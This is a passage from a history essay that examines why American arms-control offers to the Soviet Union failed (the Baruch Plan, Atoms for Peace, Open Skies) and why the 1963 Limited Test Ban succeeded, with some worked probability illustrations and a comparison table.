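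Seventeen days later the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another underwater. The timing was partly an accident. The navy had scheduled the first test for 15 May to find out whether its ships could survive an atomic war. President Harry Truman postponed it because of the talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016). But some Americans saw the bomb as an aid to diplomacy. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime science adviser, argued that the Russians were more likely to accept effective controls if the United States kept making bombs.

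The United States invited observers from every country on the UN's atomic commission, to support its claim that the tests were defensive. One of the two Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the tests were meant "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were not afraid. Back in San Francisco, he told reporters that his country was preparing its own test, according to Time.

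But the tests can hardly have caused the Soviet refusal. On 19 June, before the first explosion, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko had presented a rival plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. On 24 July he told a closed UN meeting that Baruch's plan was unacceptable. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, stresses that the plan's new authority would decide by majority vote and that the United States could count on a majority.

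Each plan required the other side to take the main risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have to destroy their bombs before they had a reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was doing.

An invented example illustrates how much trust Baruch was asking for. Suppose Soviet leaders rate the harm of an American monopoly at 100, of both countries having bombs at 40, and of neither having them at 10. If they reject the plan, they build a bomb and the harm is 40. If they accept it, the harm is 10 if the Americans keep their promise to give up their bombs and 100 if they do not. They should accept only if they think the chance that the Americans will keep it is above 67%. Demonstrating the bomb's power makes that promise more valuable, but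 it also makes a broken promise more dangerous. If a demonstration convinces Soviet leaders that a monopoly would do twice as much harm, and the other figures stay the same, the required chance rises to 84%.

Soviet documents suggest that no promise would have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946. In October a Soviet scientist warned Molotov that the Soviet side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. Molotov then obtained Stalin's approval to propose inspectors under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin needed an alternative that looked reasonable because he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly. He had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before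 Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

### Atoms for Peace and Open Skies

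President Dwight Eisenhower tried a smaller step in December 1953. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He also said that American atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. Twelve weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a force of 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

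The proposal could have increased the American lead, even though it looked generous. If the United States had 1,000 units of bomb material and gave 90, while the Soviet Union had 100 and gave 30, the American advantage would grow from 10:1 to 13:1. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its position.

The Soviet government wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons first, and Molotov objected that civilian reactors could produce material for bombs. The Soviet and American governments kept talking, and in 1957 they joined other countries in founding the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency promoted and inspected civilian nuclear work, but it did not reduce either country's arsenal. The American stockpile had roughly doubled between 1953 and 1955.

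At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed an exchange with the Soviet Union called Open Skies. Each country would give the other plans of its military bases and let it photograph them from the air, so that neither could prepare a surprise attack unnoticed. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, seemed interested, but Khrushchev, who had more power, called it a spying scheme. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, a 1956 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that the offer had backfired. According to the article, the Soviets had become more hostile, and American negotiators had committed themselves to the idea so publicly that they gave the Soviets something to bargain with.

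The Soviet Union would have given up more than the United States. Foreigners could already learn much about American bases from newspapers and congressional hearings, while secrecy was one of the few military advantages the Soviet Union had. It later allowed Khrushchev to boast about missiles he did not possess. In his memoirs he explained that he disliked foreign inspectors because "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was writing about nuclear tests, but the same fear applies to aerial photography. The year after the summit, the United States began photographing Soviet territory from U-2 aircraft without permission, which must have made the offer look even more like a request for intelligence.

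American records give some support to the view that such offers were propaganda. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a pause in nuclear tests could put the Russians "on the spot", and complained that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes this record and also shows that in 1958 he told a leading opponent of a test ban that the alternative was an endless arms race. He seems to have wanted both good publicity and an agreement.

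### Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests on its own in March 1958, and the United States and Britain joined the pause that autumn. The pause lasted almost three years. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research centre CNA, calls it a success that ended in failure, and attributes the failure to doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing and each side's wish to win over public opinion. The Americans made matters worse in January 1959 by announcing that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than experts from both sides had agreed the previous summer. They had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy hid the error for years. Soviet negotiators took the announcement as a diversion. Khrushchev resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

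The Americans at first wanted a ban on all nuclear tests to include 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, enough to examine a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose at random, 20 inspections would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. The chance would fall to 35% with eight inspections and 14% with the three that Khrushchev would allow. Kennedy was prepared to accept as few as five or six, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that even an imperfect ban was safer than none. But the two sides never agreed on a number.

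The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. Shortly before Christmas, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). The initiative therefore came partly from the Soviet side. On 10 June 1963, after months of secret messages, Kennedy gave a speech at American University asking Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*).

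Kennedy's promise was a concession, since US military chiefs wanted to keep testing in every environment. But the United States could still test underground, and Kennedy could withdraw the promise whenever the Soviets tested. By the standards of costly signalling it was a modest gesture, because a hostile government could have made it too. Khrushchev nevertheless called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Ten days after the speech, the two countries agreed to set up an emergency communications link.

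In Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered before. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague then proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. Khrushchev agreed, and the three governments initialled the treaty ten days later. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy won over the military chiefs by accepting their conditions, including continued testing.

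Harriman thought Khrushchev cared most about his quarrel with China. China was preparing to test a bomb and would refuse to sign, so a popular treaty would isolate it. The Chinese government saw it the same way, and its main newspaper called the treaty a "U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple", according to The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China’s 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up*. Khrushchev also wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. But he ignored American hints about joint action against the Chinese bomb programme, so the quarrel did not make him willing to do whatever Kennedy wanted.

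The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both countries made underground testing routine and kept developing new weapons. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and France continued testing in the atmosphere. The day after the negotiators finished, Khrushchev warned that the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race", as quoted in Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*.

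### Why the test ban succeeded where earlier offers failed

The table compares what each offer would have required.

| Offer | What the rival would give up | What the leader would give up before the rival acted | Could each side check from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday | Its hope of catching up | Nothing | Mostly |
| Baruch Plan | Its bomb project and its secrecy | Nothing | No |
| Atoms for Peace | Part of a small stock of bomb material | Nothing | Contributions, but not what remained |
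| Open Skies | Its secrecy | Nothing | No, the flights were themselves the check |
| Test ban | Tests above ground and under water | Atmospheric tests, while the rival also refrained | Yes |

The test ban required the fewest concessions from the weaker side. Khrushchev could keep his weapons, his secrets and his chance of catching up. Kennedy had also stopped atmospheric tests before the negotiations began, rather than promising to stop at the end. It clearly helped that the ban was easy to verify, but that cannot have been enough, because Germany and Britain could also have observed most of each other's shipbuilding and still failed to agree on limits.

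The terms alone do not explain the success either. The United States had proposed a similar limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev turned it down until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban crisis had frightened him, his quarrel with China had worsened, and talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections. Kennedy's friendlier tone may have mattered too. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

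The five offers in the table are too few to show which explanation matters most, since there are at least as many plausible explanations as offers. The rivals also differed. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and Tirpitz had spent his career building a fleet, while Khrushchev already had hydrogen bombs and could more easily stop some tests. Historians also remember these offers because powerful governments made them publicly, and quieter offers may have had different results.

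The repeated test-ban offers come closest to a controlled comparison, because Khrushchev considered much the same proposal several times. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons throughout, and it had publicly exposed his bluff about Soviet missiles in October 1961. He still refused a limited ban in 1962, so American strength alone cannot explain why he accepted one in 1963.
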